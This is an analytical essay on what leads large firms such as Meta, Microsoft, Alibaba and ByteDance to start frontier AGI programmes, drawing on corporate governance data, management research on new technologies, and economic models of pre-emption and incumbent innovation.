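# What determines whether large firms start frontier AGI programmes

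## What counts as starting a frontier AGI programme

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, much as people do. For most of the field's history, each AI system typically did one thing. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat Garry Kasparov but could do almost nothing else. Since the 2010s, a few developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have set out to build AGI. Many other companies earn enough to fund their own attempt, but few make one.

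Companies can rename departments, buy shares in other developers and talk about superintelligence on earnings calls without starting a frontier AGI programme. Outsiders struggle to distinguish these moves from a real attempt, so any account of why some firms start and others do not needs a definition that separates the two.

### Basic terms

In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) define "AGI" by breadth alone, so a system can be general without being very sophisticated. They use "human-level AI" for systems comparable to people and "superintelligence" for those that significantly exceed them, though companies use these terms less carefully.

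Today's candidates for AGI are built from large general-purpose models. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes two stages of making one. In pre-training, developers run a vast body of text and other data through the model, adjusting its parameters (internal values) until it predicts well what comes next. In fine-tuning, they adapt the model to particular tasks. After pre-training and before fine-tuning, the model is called the base model. In its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes its own base model as having broad predictive competence and knowledge, but says its behaviour is not settled until later training.

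All this takes compute, meaning chips and the time they run. A common rule of thumb estimates that pre-training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where D is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, and N is the number of parameters used on each token. Lockwood's *MAI-1* reports 30 trillion tokens for Microsoft's base model and 35 billion active parameters for the finished model built on it. That comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which Microsoft spread over 8,192 Nvidia chips.

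### Three tests

A firm has a frontier AGI programme if it runs an internal effort with general intelligence as the stated aim (the aim test), is trying through that effort to train its own general-purpose models at or near the best existing level (the training test), and sustains and funds the work (the commitment test).

A firm passes the aim test if its leaders have said publicly that they want to build general intelligence, under whatever name. The test is not enough on its own, because leaders can state this aim without acting on it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also argues that AGI has no agreed definition and serves largely as marketing. It cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would be reached once AI could make $100 billion in profits. The test is still useful because it excludes companies that promise only better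 office software, whose engineers are working towards a different goal.

Meta passes easily. In April 2026, City AM's *Big Tech results* quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as wanting to build "personal superintelligence for billions of people". Microsoft is harder to place. When it set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, it called its goal "humanist superintelligence". Mynavi News' *Microsoft、スーパーインテリジェンスチーム新設 「人間中心の超知能」構想を推進* (2025) described this as problem-solving technology under human control, in contrast to a general superintelligence with unlimited autonomy. Read strictly, that is a promise not to build general superintelligence. But by June 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the team, had told a Microsoft conference that the company could create AGI itself, according to Inc. Russia (2026). On balance Microsoft passes, though it is not certain what its leaders mean.

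To pass the training test, a firm must pre-train its own base models, and those models must be close to the best. Fine-tuning another developer's model does not count. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is a doubtful case because it relies on a rival's work. Microsoft stresses that it has avoided distillation. How close is close enough is a judgement, but a year behind the leading models is a reasonable outer limit.

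To pass the commitment test, a firm must have set aside money, computing power and people for several years ahead, under someone with the authority to use them. Observers can rarely wait to see whether the firm keeps that commitment, so they have to rely on budgets, hires and plans, all of which a new chief executive can cancel.

### What the tests rule out

Most AI work at large companies is product work. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, adapts technology from Anthropic. Building it took skill and money, but a company with no models of its own could have done it.

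An academic-style research laboratory comes closer to being a frontier AGI programme, but it can produce a field's central idea while its parent company has no programme to exploit that idea. Google Brain, an internal research group, produced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Fitzgerald and colleagues still left Google Brain off their 2020 list of AGI projects because they judged its work to be mainly machine learning and not focused enough on AGI. Google merged the group with DeepMind in 2023.

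Some large firms also invest in other developers. Vipra and Korinek (2023) list Microsoft as a large investor in OpenAI and Inflection, Alphabet and Salesforce in Anthropic, and Nvidia and Oracle in Cohere. An investor gets a share of the returns and often access to the models, but not a team that knows how to train the next model.

Renaming a division is the easiest step a firm can take, so it is more useful to ask what the staff of a new "superintelligence" division can do that they could not do before. That depends on how many chips they control, whom they have hired, and whether they can refuse product requests. A name can also disappear, as when Maluuba, a Montréal company whose stated vision was to solve AGI, became part of Microsoft in 2017 and was then absorbed into Microsoft's research arm in the city.

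### Earlier counts of AGI projects

Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to count AGI projects well before the current spending began. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45, most of them academic or corporate. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues listed 72 in 37 countries.

Most of the apparent growth from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 came from a wider search. The 2020 team added the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017: Baum's 45, another 24 that were still active in 2020, and one that had since stopped. They warned that even 72 was a lower bound, because they used only public information and searched mainly in English.

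One survey of AGI projects counted a project if its members said they were working towards AGI, or did research to build something that others regard as AGI. The project also had to have posted a visible update within three years, and a blog post was enough. The survey excluded groups working only on deep learning, the method behind today's large models, unless they named AGI as their goal. The smallest projects had about five full-time people or fewer, and the "large" category began at around 50.

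Of the 72 projects, 39 were based at least partly in private companies, 15 in academic institutions and six in public corporations. They include units of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Uber. Fitzgerald and colleagues also looked at Apple, Amazon and Alibaba but left them out because they found no indications of an AGI project, though they noted Apple's reputation for secrecy.

Few of the 72 projects on the 2020 list would pass a training test. Two of the four largest were brain-research projects in Lausanne, and the other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. Inc. Russia reports that Microsoft's 2019 contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research, yet the list includes Microsoft Research AI. These can both be true if the list was based on what researchers hoped for and the contract limited what the company could build.

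Fitzgerald and colleagues also guessed in the survey that the growing number of private companies might reflect "profit-R&D synergy", where long-term AGI research also makes money in the short term. That guess has held up well. In April 2026 City AM put revenue from Microsoft's AI products at $37 billion a year. This is revenue rather than profit, but hardly anyone could have sold the by-products of AGI research on that scale in 2020.

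### Starting and arriving

A firm can start a programme while its models are still far behind the best. The clearest current case is Microsoft, which released MAI-1-preview in August 2025 after training it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The model ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a public site for comparing models, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, as Dataconomy's *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2025) reported.

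MAI-Thinking-1 followed in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) claimed a score of 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard programming test, and placed the model alongside Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, based on the published benchmarks as a whole. The Decoder's assessment deserves more weight because Microsoft chose which comparison to present.

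By October 2026 Microsoft had finished pre-training a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), it beat the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) that Microsoft compared it with in its own tests. The announcement does not show that it matches the best closed models, and the model still needed post-training.

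Microsoft has started a frontier AGI programme but does not yet have a leading model. Suleyman spoke of "very early days". A definition that required a leading model would miss most programmes in their first years, when firms decide whether to continue.

### What a programme costs and who can pay

A well-resourced firm is one that could pay for a frontier AGI programme for several years from cash flow, borrowing or its owner's wealth.

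The MAI-Base-2 run used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. Exame reports no price, but the run would have cost about $73 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour, or about $146 million at $10.

One run is a small part of the total cost, though. Developers also train many smaller models to learn which designs and data work, and they discard some of the results. Keeping those 16,000 chips busy for a year would use 140 million chip-hours, or $700 million at the same assumed $5. A thousand staff at an assumed average of $1 million each would add $1 billion, bringing the total to $1.7 billion a year before data. These figures are illustrative, not taken from any developer's accounts, and a developer at the frontier may use far more chips. Multiplying the total by ten to allow for that gives $17 billion a year.

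LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) put expected capital spending in 2026 at about $175 billion for Microsoft, $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet and $150 billion for Meta. Even the inflated estimate is about a tenth of Microsoft's figure. Most of this spending is not for AGI, because it builds data centres that also serve paying customers. Google's cloud unit had more than $460 billion of contracted work outstanding in April, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

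The money is less loose than it was. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) carried a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle:

| January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | about $421bn (arithmetic) | $542.9bn |
| Capital spending | about $277bn (arithmetic) | $556.9bn |
| Left over | $143.5bn | –$14bn |

Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Microsoft was the only one of the four largest data-centre operators with cash left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, at $18.6 billion. The others are drawing on reserves and borrowing. LaC News24 counted $218 billion of bonds from the same five firms in nine months. A company in this position can still afford a programme, but its leaders now have to defend the expense to lenders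 and shareholders, whereas in 2025 they could pay for it from the cash left over.

### Ability and choice

Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, defines a "fully general tech company" as one that could become a world leader in almost any industry within about a year if its board and chief executive agreed to try. A company that could do this but chooses not to, perhaps to avoid regulators or a danger to the public, still qualifies. Critch was thinking of companies far more capable than today's, and in 2022 he expected the first to appear between 2027 and 2033.

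A firm is able to start a frontier AGI programme if one would exist within a year or two of its board and chief executive agreeing to it. This takes money, but a rich firm may still be unable to start one because a contract forbids the work or because nobody who can do it will join.

A firm that has the money still needs five things to build a working programme. Its leaders must choose to start, and it must have the legal right to do the work. It must assemble a team that includes at least some people who have already helped train a model that was among the best of its time. Individual researchers need freedom in their work, and the programme as a whole needs freedom from the parent company's product deadlines, pay rules and approvals. The firm must also persist when its early models disappoint.

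A contract can prevent a firm from starting a programme. Inc. Russia reports that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred independent AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train models. Microsoft therefore spent six years with the money for a programme but without the legal right to run one. A revision in late 2025 lifted both limits, and its superintelligence team followed almost at once.

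The order can vary in practice. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview before the revision, so it already had part of a team when it gained the right to pursue AGI.

### Which large firms pass

The table applies the three tests as of December 2026. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders set them up to do this work, because the puzzle concerns firms that had another business first, or whose owner did. The Google entry also draws on ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, which reported that Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, named the Gemini 4 models Argon and Carbon as the head of Google's frontier range in October. The entries for Amazon, Apple, SoftBank and the Chinese firms rely on the companies' own public statements and are less certain than the rest.

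| Firm | Stated aim | Own training near the frontier | Commitment for years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (US) | Yes, through DeepMind, on the 2020 list of Fitzgerald and colleagues | Yes: Gemini 4 (ynet) | Yes: has owned DeepMind since 2014 | Started |
| Meta (US) | Yes: "personal superintelligence" (City AM) | Yes, though investors see it lagging (Business Standard) | Yes: a dedicated laboratory since June 2025 (Mynavi News) | Started |
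| SpaceX, owner of xAI (US) | Yes, by xAI's own account | Yes: ahead of Microsoft in August 2025 (Dataconomy) | Yes: $278bn of investment planned for 2027 (Finance.ua) | Started |
| Microsoft (US) | Yes, with a reservation | Just: own base models, behind the best | Yes: plans to make all its own frontier models by 2030 (Inc. Russia) | Started, not arrived |
| Amazon (US) | Yes, in the name of a unit formed in 2023 | Doubtful: own Nova models, plus stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclear: most spending serves its cloud | Borderline |
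| Apple (US) | None known | No: smaller models for its own devices | No | Not started |
| Alibaba (China) | Yes: its chief executive named AGI as the main goal in February 2025 | Probably: Qwen models | Yes: a three-year plan worth 380bn yuan, cloud included | Probably started |
| ByteDance (China) | Yes, in its Seed research unit | Probably: Seed models | Probably: unit dates from 2023 | Probably started |
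| DeepSeek (China) | Yes, since its founding in 2023 | Yes: V3.2 was the yardstick in June 2026 (The Decoder) | Yes, on its owner's money | Started |
| Tencent and Baidu (China) | Both on the 2020 list | Own models, distance from the best unclear | Unclear | Unresolved |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Yes: its founder speaks of artificial superintelligence | No: relies on its stake in OpenAI | Yes, as an investor | Not started |

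Amazon is the most borderline case. It has a unit with AGI in its name, which it has since reorganised, and it trains models from scratch. But it also profits from the success of two outside developers, and it would have built most of its data centres even without AGI ambitions. Evidence that its own best model stays within a year of the leading models without help from either developer would settle the question.

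A firm's entry can go out of date quickly, as Alibaba's did. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found five laboratories at Alibaba, all doing narrow work on things like speech and vision. Less than five years later, its chief executive was putting AGI first. Alibaba's 380 billion yuan spending plan also covers ordinary cloud computing, so that figure overstates the size of its AGI programme.

DeepSeek is on the list only because the definition of "well-resourced" includes an owner's wealth. It trains its own models, and its money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. SoftBank is far larger than High-Flyer, but it buys shares in a company that trains its own models.

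## Leaders' beliefs and their power to commit the firm

Leaders' statements about AGI are a poor guide to what their firms will do, partly because being "committed to AGI" can mean several things. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, talks about artificial superintelligence more than almost any other head of a large company, yet SoftBank relies on OpenAI to build it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies declaring AGI milestones were only gaming benchmarks, but Microsoft set up its superintelligence team nine months later.

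### Feasibility, fit and authority

A leader may think AGI is feasible within the period the firm plans for. They may also believe the firm should build AGI itself instead of licensing it or buying shares in a developer. Finally, they may have the authority to spend on a programme for years even if directors, shareholders or senior colleagues object.

A simple calculation shows why belief in feasibility is not enough. Let p be the probability that someone builds AGI in time to matter, and q the firm's chance of being among the builders if it tries. Building AGI would be worth B to the firm, and access to somebody else's would be worth L. The programme costs C. If a firm that tries and fails can still buy access, trying is worthwhile when

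p × q × (B − L) > C

Suppose B − L is $200 billion and C is $20 billion. A leader who is 90% sure of AGI but gives the firm only a 10% chance of success expects to gain $18 billion, which is less than C, so the firm should not build. A leader who is only 40% sure of AGI but gives the firm a 40% chance expects to gain $32 billion, which is more than C, so the firm should build. The figures are invented, but Son could be the first kind of leader and Nadella the second without either being inconsistent.

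Authority matters, though it is not part of the formula, because other people in the firm will use different numbers in it and somebody has to be able to overrule them.

### Research on managers and new technology

In *Discontinuities and senior management*, Kaplan, Murray and Henderson (2003) used 23 years of data on 15 large, established pharmaceutical firms to test whether a firm's response to biotechnology, then a new technology, depended on its senior team recognising that it was important. After allowing for other explanations, they concluded that recognition "may be an important predictor of action". Their caution is warranted because 15 firms over 23 years give at most 345 yearly observations, and far fewer independent cases, since a senior team's outlook changes slowly.

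Eggers and Kaplan (2009, *Cognition and Renewal*) studied when communications firms entered the market for fibre-optic products. Their hazard-rate model estimated the chance that a firm still outside the market would enter in the next period. Firms entered sooner when their chief executives paid attention to the new technology and the industry it affected, and later when their chief executives focused on existing technologies.

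Chief executives' beliefs seem to influence what their firms invest in, and not just reflect what the firms are already good at or stand to profit from. In *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, Kaplan (2008) studied 71 communications firms and found that the chief executive's outlook, the firm's capabilities and its incentives each separately mattered for later investment in optical technology.

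Polaroid shows that a firm can struggle with a new technology even when its managers foresee it. The main account is a case study by Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*. The dates and figures here come from *Polaroid*, an MIT lecture by Davies (2009) that draws on it. Polaroid formed a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40% of its research and development budget on digital imaging. But it did not sell its PDC-2000 digital camera until 1996, and in 1997 more than 90% of its revenue still came from established products.

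Polaroid's managers thought of cameras as razors and film as blades, because the firm made its money on film. Digital cameras use no film, so although the managers believed in the technology, they saw no way to profit from it that made sense to them. The company had earlier spent eight and a half years and $500 million on a single instant camera, the SX-70, so impatience was not the problem. Polaroid's leaders believed the technology was feasible and had the authority to commit the firm, but they were wrong about fit. Polaroid is only one firm, chosen because its story was interesting, so it cannot show how common this mistake is.

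The clearest effect sizes come from a study of electric utilities. In *Looking out of the window & into the mirror*, Eklund, Raj and Eggers (2022) studied 70 US utilities from 2003 to 2019, when rooftop solar panels began to threaten the business of selling power from large plants. They counted words about the new and old businesses in managers' prepared remarks on 2,692 earnings calls, then compared each firm's counts with the share of its household customers who, a year later, had meters for feeding solar power back to the grid.

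On average, talking more about the new business had no statistically clear effect on adoption (p = 0.17). The average concealed large differences between firms:

| Condition inside the firm | Effect where the condition is low | Effect where it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the old business | +0.37 | –0.07 |
| Number of subsidiaries | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Attention to internal reorganisation | +0.07 | +0.26 |

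Each figure is the change in adoption, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in attention to the new business. "Low" and "high" are the bottom and top tenths of firms. Firms that talked more about solar tended to have more solar customers, mainly if they were not also talking a great deal about power stations. Simple firms and firms that were reorganising also did better.

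Eklund and colleagues limit their causal claims. Their measure is also weak because households decide whether to buy solar panels, and a utility can only encourage or obstruct them. They did not find the same pattern when they looked at whether utilities stopped investing in old plants.

Kaplan's fieldwork inside a communications company she calls CommCorp suggests that people within a firm can hold competing views of a technology, whereas these studies treat the firm as having one view, usually the chief executive's. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a senior scientist named Hugh wanted to respond to the crash in the optical market by investing aggressively in fibre for consumers. His colleagues disagreed about the future value of fibre, the level of demand and whether optical technology was appropriate at all. A chief executive who believes in a technology still has to persuade colleagues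 who disagree, or have enough power to overrule them.

### How far the findings apply to AGI

The direction of these findings probably carries over to AGI, but the sizes of the effects do not. Biotechnology, fibre optics and solar panels already worked when managers had to judge them. Nobody has built AGI, so leaders are acting on forecasts, and well-informed people can disagree more widely. The leader's own belief should therefore matter more than it did in the older cases. Authority should also matter more because of the expense, since few pharmaceutical executives had to defend a project costing several billion dollars a year with no product at the end of it.

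Word counts would now be a poor measure of leaders' attention to AI, because almost every large firm's chief executive talks about it on earnings calls, including those who only plan to buy it. Executives who have already decided to invest will also start talking about the investment, so the talk may be a result of the decision rather than a cause. Eklund and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring attention a year before adoption, but firms plan data centres several years ahead, so the decision could still have come first.

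Only about a dozen well-resourced companies are plausible candidates for a frontier AGI programme, which is too few for a regression that tests several explanations. The evidence therefore has to come from individual cases. Meta is the best place to start because its leader's authority is publicly documented.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. He told The Verge that the products he wanted would require it, and admitted that he had no short definition of it. Meta had already been releasing Llama language models for almost a year, so it had begun training them before he announced the aim.

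In June 2025 Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was creating Meta Superintelligence Labs and that superintelligence was coming into view. The following April, Meta (2026) announced the lab's first model together with quarterly revenue of $56.3 billion, up 33% from a year earlier, and costs of $33.4 billion, up 35%.

Zuckerberg's case for spending on AI rests largely on how well it fits Meta's business. Stratechery's *Tech Philosophy and AI Opportunity*, an analyst's essay from 2025, argues that AI improves what Meta already sells and that Meta, unlike Google, has no search business for AI to damage. Meta also has a defensive reason to invest, because people spend time with AI that they might otherwise spend on its apps. Temperament also matters, according to the essay, because Zuckerberg thinks computers should do things for people, whereas Apple has always preferred to make tools.

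Zuckerberg gave shareholders a similar commercial account in May 2026. According to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026), an automated news report, he listed four opportunities: better apps and advertising, personal agents, business agents and AI hardware. None of these requires superintelligence, so a leader who doubted AGI altogether might have approved much of the same spending. This makes it hard to say how much of Meta's programme depends on Zuckerberg's belief in AGI.

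Zuckerberg's authority is easier to measure. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. In its *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), sent to shareholders before that year's annual meeting, Meta reported that he held 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes. He held only about 13.5% of the total number of shares. An owner of Class B shares needs just over one eleventh of all shares for a majority of the votes, so Zuckerberg could sell almost a third of his holding and keep his majority.

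Other investors dislike this arrangement. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors with social and religious concerns, has quoted Meta's warning that its founder's control limits other shareholders' influence. At Meta's 2026 meeting, shareholders voted on a proposal to move to one vote per share. The proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, suggested phasing out the extra votes over seven years. Meta's board opposed the change, arguing that the present structure lets directors and managers "focus on the long term".

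The proposal won 26.5% of the vote. Meta (2026) reported that shares with 92.19% of the voting power were present, which means Zuckerberg had about two thirds of the votes cast or available at the meeting. The blogger corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, recalculated the results without his shares and found 85.2% in favour of equal votes and 79.4% in favour of Zuckerberg as a director. Most of the other investors apparently wanted him to stay and to be accountable to them. John Elkann, another director, got 82.7% with Zuckerberg's votes but would have fallen short of a majority without them, at 44.6%.

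The share price is a better guide on AI spending, since none of those votes was about it. Meta's shares fell by about a tenth in one day in April 2024, according to press reports at the time, when Zuckerberg said that AI spending would grow well before it earned much. They fell about 11% in October 2025 after another spending increase, although a tax charge of nearly $16 billion also hurt those results. Zuckerberg kept spending after both falls.

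By 2026 Meta's spending was very large relative to its income. LaC News24 estimated capital spending of $150 billion, which is 1.8 times Meta's 2025 operating income of $83.3 billion. According to Barchart, the company's finance chief told shareholders that AI was its highest-priority use of capital and that Meta had bought back no shares for two quarters.

Investors can still put pressure on a leader who holds a majority of votes. In October 2022 Altimeter Capital, a shareholder, published a letter asking Meta to cut staff and limit its spending on virtual worlds. Meta's shares then lost about a quarter of their value in a day, and in November Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts. He could have refused, but Meta pays many of its engineers partly in shares, so a falling price makes them more expensive to keep, and a company that borrows needs lenders to trust it.

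Even then, Zuckerberg protected the project investors disliked most. Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. His authority hardly changed between 2021, when he renamed the company after virtual worlds, and 2025, but his beliefs did, and Meta started its superintelligence laboratory only after they had changed. This is decent evidence that authority alone does not start an AGI programme. The earlier bet on virtual worlds has yet to pay off, which shows why other shareholders might want a veto.

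### Alibaba and ByteDance

China's two largest candidates are useful to compare because both declared their aim, but one did so far more publicly. The comparison relies on company statements and press reports.

At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu went beyond the AGI goal he had set that February, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the real destination. Alibaba also presented Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, at the event. Wu predicted that large models would become the next operating system and AI clouds the next computers. That future would suit Alibaba's existing business, because the company rents out computing and would profit from it.

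In January 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, created a long-term AGI research project called Seed Edge inside its Seed unit, though its leaders gave no speech comparable to Wu's. Chinese press reports said that Seed Edge researchers would have their own computing resources and longer review periods than product teams.

By late 2026 both companies were still training general-purpose models of their own, so neither had abandoned its declared aim. Alibaba talked more about its aim but was not obviously spending more. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned about 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026, while Alibaba's three-year plan of 380 billion yuan averages about 127 billion a year. ByteDance may have said less simply because it is private and does not have to explain itself to stock market investors.

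Wu's promise is easier to check than ByteDance's because he attached a sum of money to it. The check is still weak, because the sum includes ordinary cloud computing and neither company publishes the share of its chips that it uses for frontier training. ByteDance has published many models under the Seed name but has said little about which of them, if any, came out of Seed Edge, its long-term project.

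### Whether stated belief predicts action

Leaders' statements about AGI do not reliably predict whether their firms will try to build it. Some firms that profess belief in AGI are not building it, and some that doubt it are. SoftBank is the clearest example of a firm that professes belief but is not building AGI. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away and that he had been born to bring it about.

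Baidu trains its own Ernie models even though its founder, Robin Li, said in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years off. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was less sceptical, since he mocked claims to have achieved AGI more than he denied that it was possible. Both men had ordinary commercial reasons to want their own models, because a search or software company that depends on a rival's model has to pay the rival's price.

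Statements about AGI therefore predict what a firm calls its programme better than they predict whether it trains models. They are still somewhat informative, because a firm that wants AGI has a reason to continue after its models are good enough to sell, while a firm that wants models only for its products can stop there. This difference would be visible in a downturn, but none of these firms has yet had to choose between its AGI programme and staying solvent.

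The timing of the statements makes prediction even harder. Meta and Alibaba both trained large models first and named AGI as the goal later. A leader may start to believe in AGI because the firm's own models keep improving, in which case the programme produces the belief. Google may be an exception. The Stratechery essay traces Google's AI work to its founders, who wanted from the start to give people an answer instead of a list of links, even though an answer leaves less room for advertising.

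### Safety as a reason not to start

A leader could believe that AGI is feasible but decide not to build it because he or she thinks it is dangerous. No large firm is publicly known to have cited danger or legal liability as its reason for having no programme. Firms rarely explain why they didn't start a project, so a few may have had these reasons privately.

Worries of this kind have affected how firms release models and how they describe their aims. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff the company had to move more carefully than a start-up because its reputation was at greater risk. Google was training large language models throughout. In December 2025, while he was expanding Microsoft's programme, Mustafa Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company would stop developing a system if it might escape human control.

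During 2026, several people at leading AI developers called for more caution or a slower pace. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", according to A News. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, and he criticised others in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable. He wrote that companies would have to act differently to give people more control, but he did not offer to close his laboratory.

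Wang's position is common and can be consistent. Someone who thinks that others will build AGI regardless may prefer to help build it, so as to have some influence over how it happens. The weakness is that every developer can reason this way at once, and each programme then becomes part of the reason for the others. So far, fear of AGI has done more to encourage leaders to start programmes, as belief in its feasibility does, than to deter them.

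### Is a convinced leader with control enough?

Accounts of AI companies often imply that a founder who believes in AGI and controls the votes is all a programme needs. The argument has four premises:

1. The leader truly believes that AGI is feasible soon.
2. A leader with control can commit the firm's money for as long as the work takes.
3. Money, once committed, produces a working programme.
4. A leader who believes in AGI will want the firm to build it.

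Outsiders can observe only what leaders say, and leaders have reasons to exaggerate. Talk of superintelligence helps to recruit researchers and can help justify heavy spending on data centres. Sincere beliefs can also change. Zuckerberg believed in virtual worlds enough to rename his company Meta, but four years later his main project was AI. A programme that depends on one leader's conviction can end when that leader changes his mind. If he has voting control, other shareholders can neither block the programme nor keep it going without his support.

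Zuckerberg's control of Meta's votes also does not give him full control of its money. He can elect every director, but he cannot make anyone lend to Meta or hold its shares, and in 2022 he made some concessions to investors. This limit has come to matter more as large firms spend more than they earn from operations. Even so, Zuckerberg raised AI spending through two sharp falls in the share price. A chief executive without a majority of votes might have survived those falls too, but would have had to persuade a board first.

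Money alone does not create a programme either. By 1996 Polaroid was spending two thirds of its research budget on digital imaging, but this had produced few successful products. Eklund and colleagues found that managers' attention mattered much less in firms with many subsidiaries, and most well-resourced firms are complicated. Meta announced in January 2024 that it was pursuing general intelligence, but needed a new laboratory and a wave of expensive hiring the following year.

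The fourth premise is the weakest, because Son is a counterexample. He is SoftBank's founder and largest shareholder, and he appears to believe in superintelligence more firmly than Zuckerberg does, yet he invests in OpenAI. To repair the premise, we have to assume that the leader also believes their own firm should build superintelligence. The argument then becomes much more plausible, and it fits Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, whose owners all wanted their own models and could pay for them without asking permission. But the revised argument assumes the decision it was supposed to explain.

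A controlling shareholder is not necessary either. Microsoft has none, and it started a programme soon after its contract with OpenAI allowed it to. Nadella needed his board's agreement, and he could make the commercial argument that a company selling AI to most of the world's large businesses should not depend on one supplier. Directors can accept that argument without having any opinion about AGI.

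## The choice between building, licensing and investing

A firm whose board does not want to depend on a single AI supplier can train its own models, license another developer's models, buy shares in a developer, or combine these options. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and used its models for six years before setting up a superintelligence team. Apple could easily afford a frontier AGI programme but licenses Google's models instead.

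Economists have long studied why established firms leave new technologies to newcomers. Their models partly explain this behaviour and also show when an established firm should move first.

### Profits the firm already earns

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Kenneth Arrow, 1962) compares the value of an invention to a monopolist with its value to a firm in a competitive market. The monopolist gains less because some of the new profits replace profits it was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it gives an established firm a weaker incentive to innovate when the new product would displace its existing profits.

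Suppose an incumbent and a possible entrant face these profits, which are invented:

| Who has the new technology | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent alone | 130 | 0 |
| The entrant alone | 60 | 50 |

If no rival threatens the incumbent, the technology takes it from 100 to 130, a gain of 30. The entrant starts with nothing and gains 50. If the technology costs 40 to develop, it is worth developing for the entrant but not for the incumbent.

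In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Gilbert and Newbery (1982) considered an incumbent whose rival is ready to enter. The incumbent's profit of 100 will rise to 130 if it gets the technology first, but fall to 60 if the entrant does. Getting the technology first is therefore worth 130 − 60 = 70 to the incumbent and only 50 to the entrant, so the incumbent will outbid the entrant. Investing in a technology to stop a rival from getting it first is called pre-emption.

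In general, let M be the incumbent's profit if it alone has the technology, D its profit if only the entrant has it, and E the entrant's profit in that case. The incumbent will pay more than the entrant when

M − D > E, or equivalently M > D + E

In the example, 130 is more than 60 + 50. The condition usually holds when the two firms would sell similar products, because a single owner does not have to compete on price. The incumbent's old profit of 100 does not appear in the condition, since the incumbent will stop earning it whoever wins.

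### Where pre-emption fails

The argument for pre-emption depends on the winner being able to shut the loser out. A drug patent might do that, but no patent has stopped firms from training large language models. Suppose the entrant will get the technology whatever the incumbent does, and that building it too would raise the incumbent's profit from 60 to 75. That gain of 15 is half what the incumbent would gain from building if it had no rival. Several firms already train similar models, so this case fits AI better than a race for a single patent does.

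Uncertainty about timing also weakens the argument. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Jennifer Reinganum (1983) studied firms that do not know when their research will succeed. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds, and its own research spending tends to end those profits sooner. She found that the incumbent invests less than the entrant if the winner will take a large enough share of the market. Many people expect AGI to give the winner such a share, so the replacement effect could matter even when rivals are close.

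The condition M > D + E can also fail because the entrant reaches customers the incumbent cannot. If the entrant earned 80 instead of 50, the two firms would earn 140 together, more than the 130 the incumbent could earn alone. The incumbent would then do better to let the entrant have the technology and bargain for part of the profit, through a licence or by buying shares.

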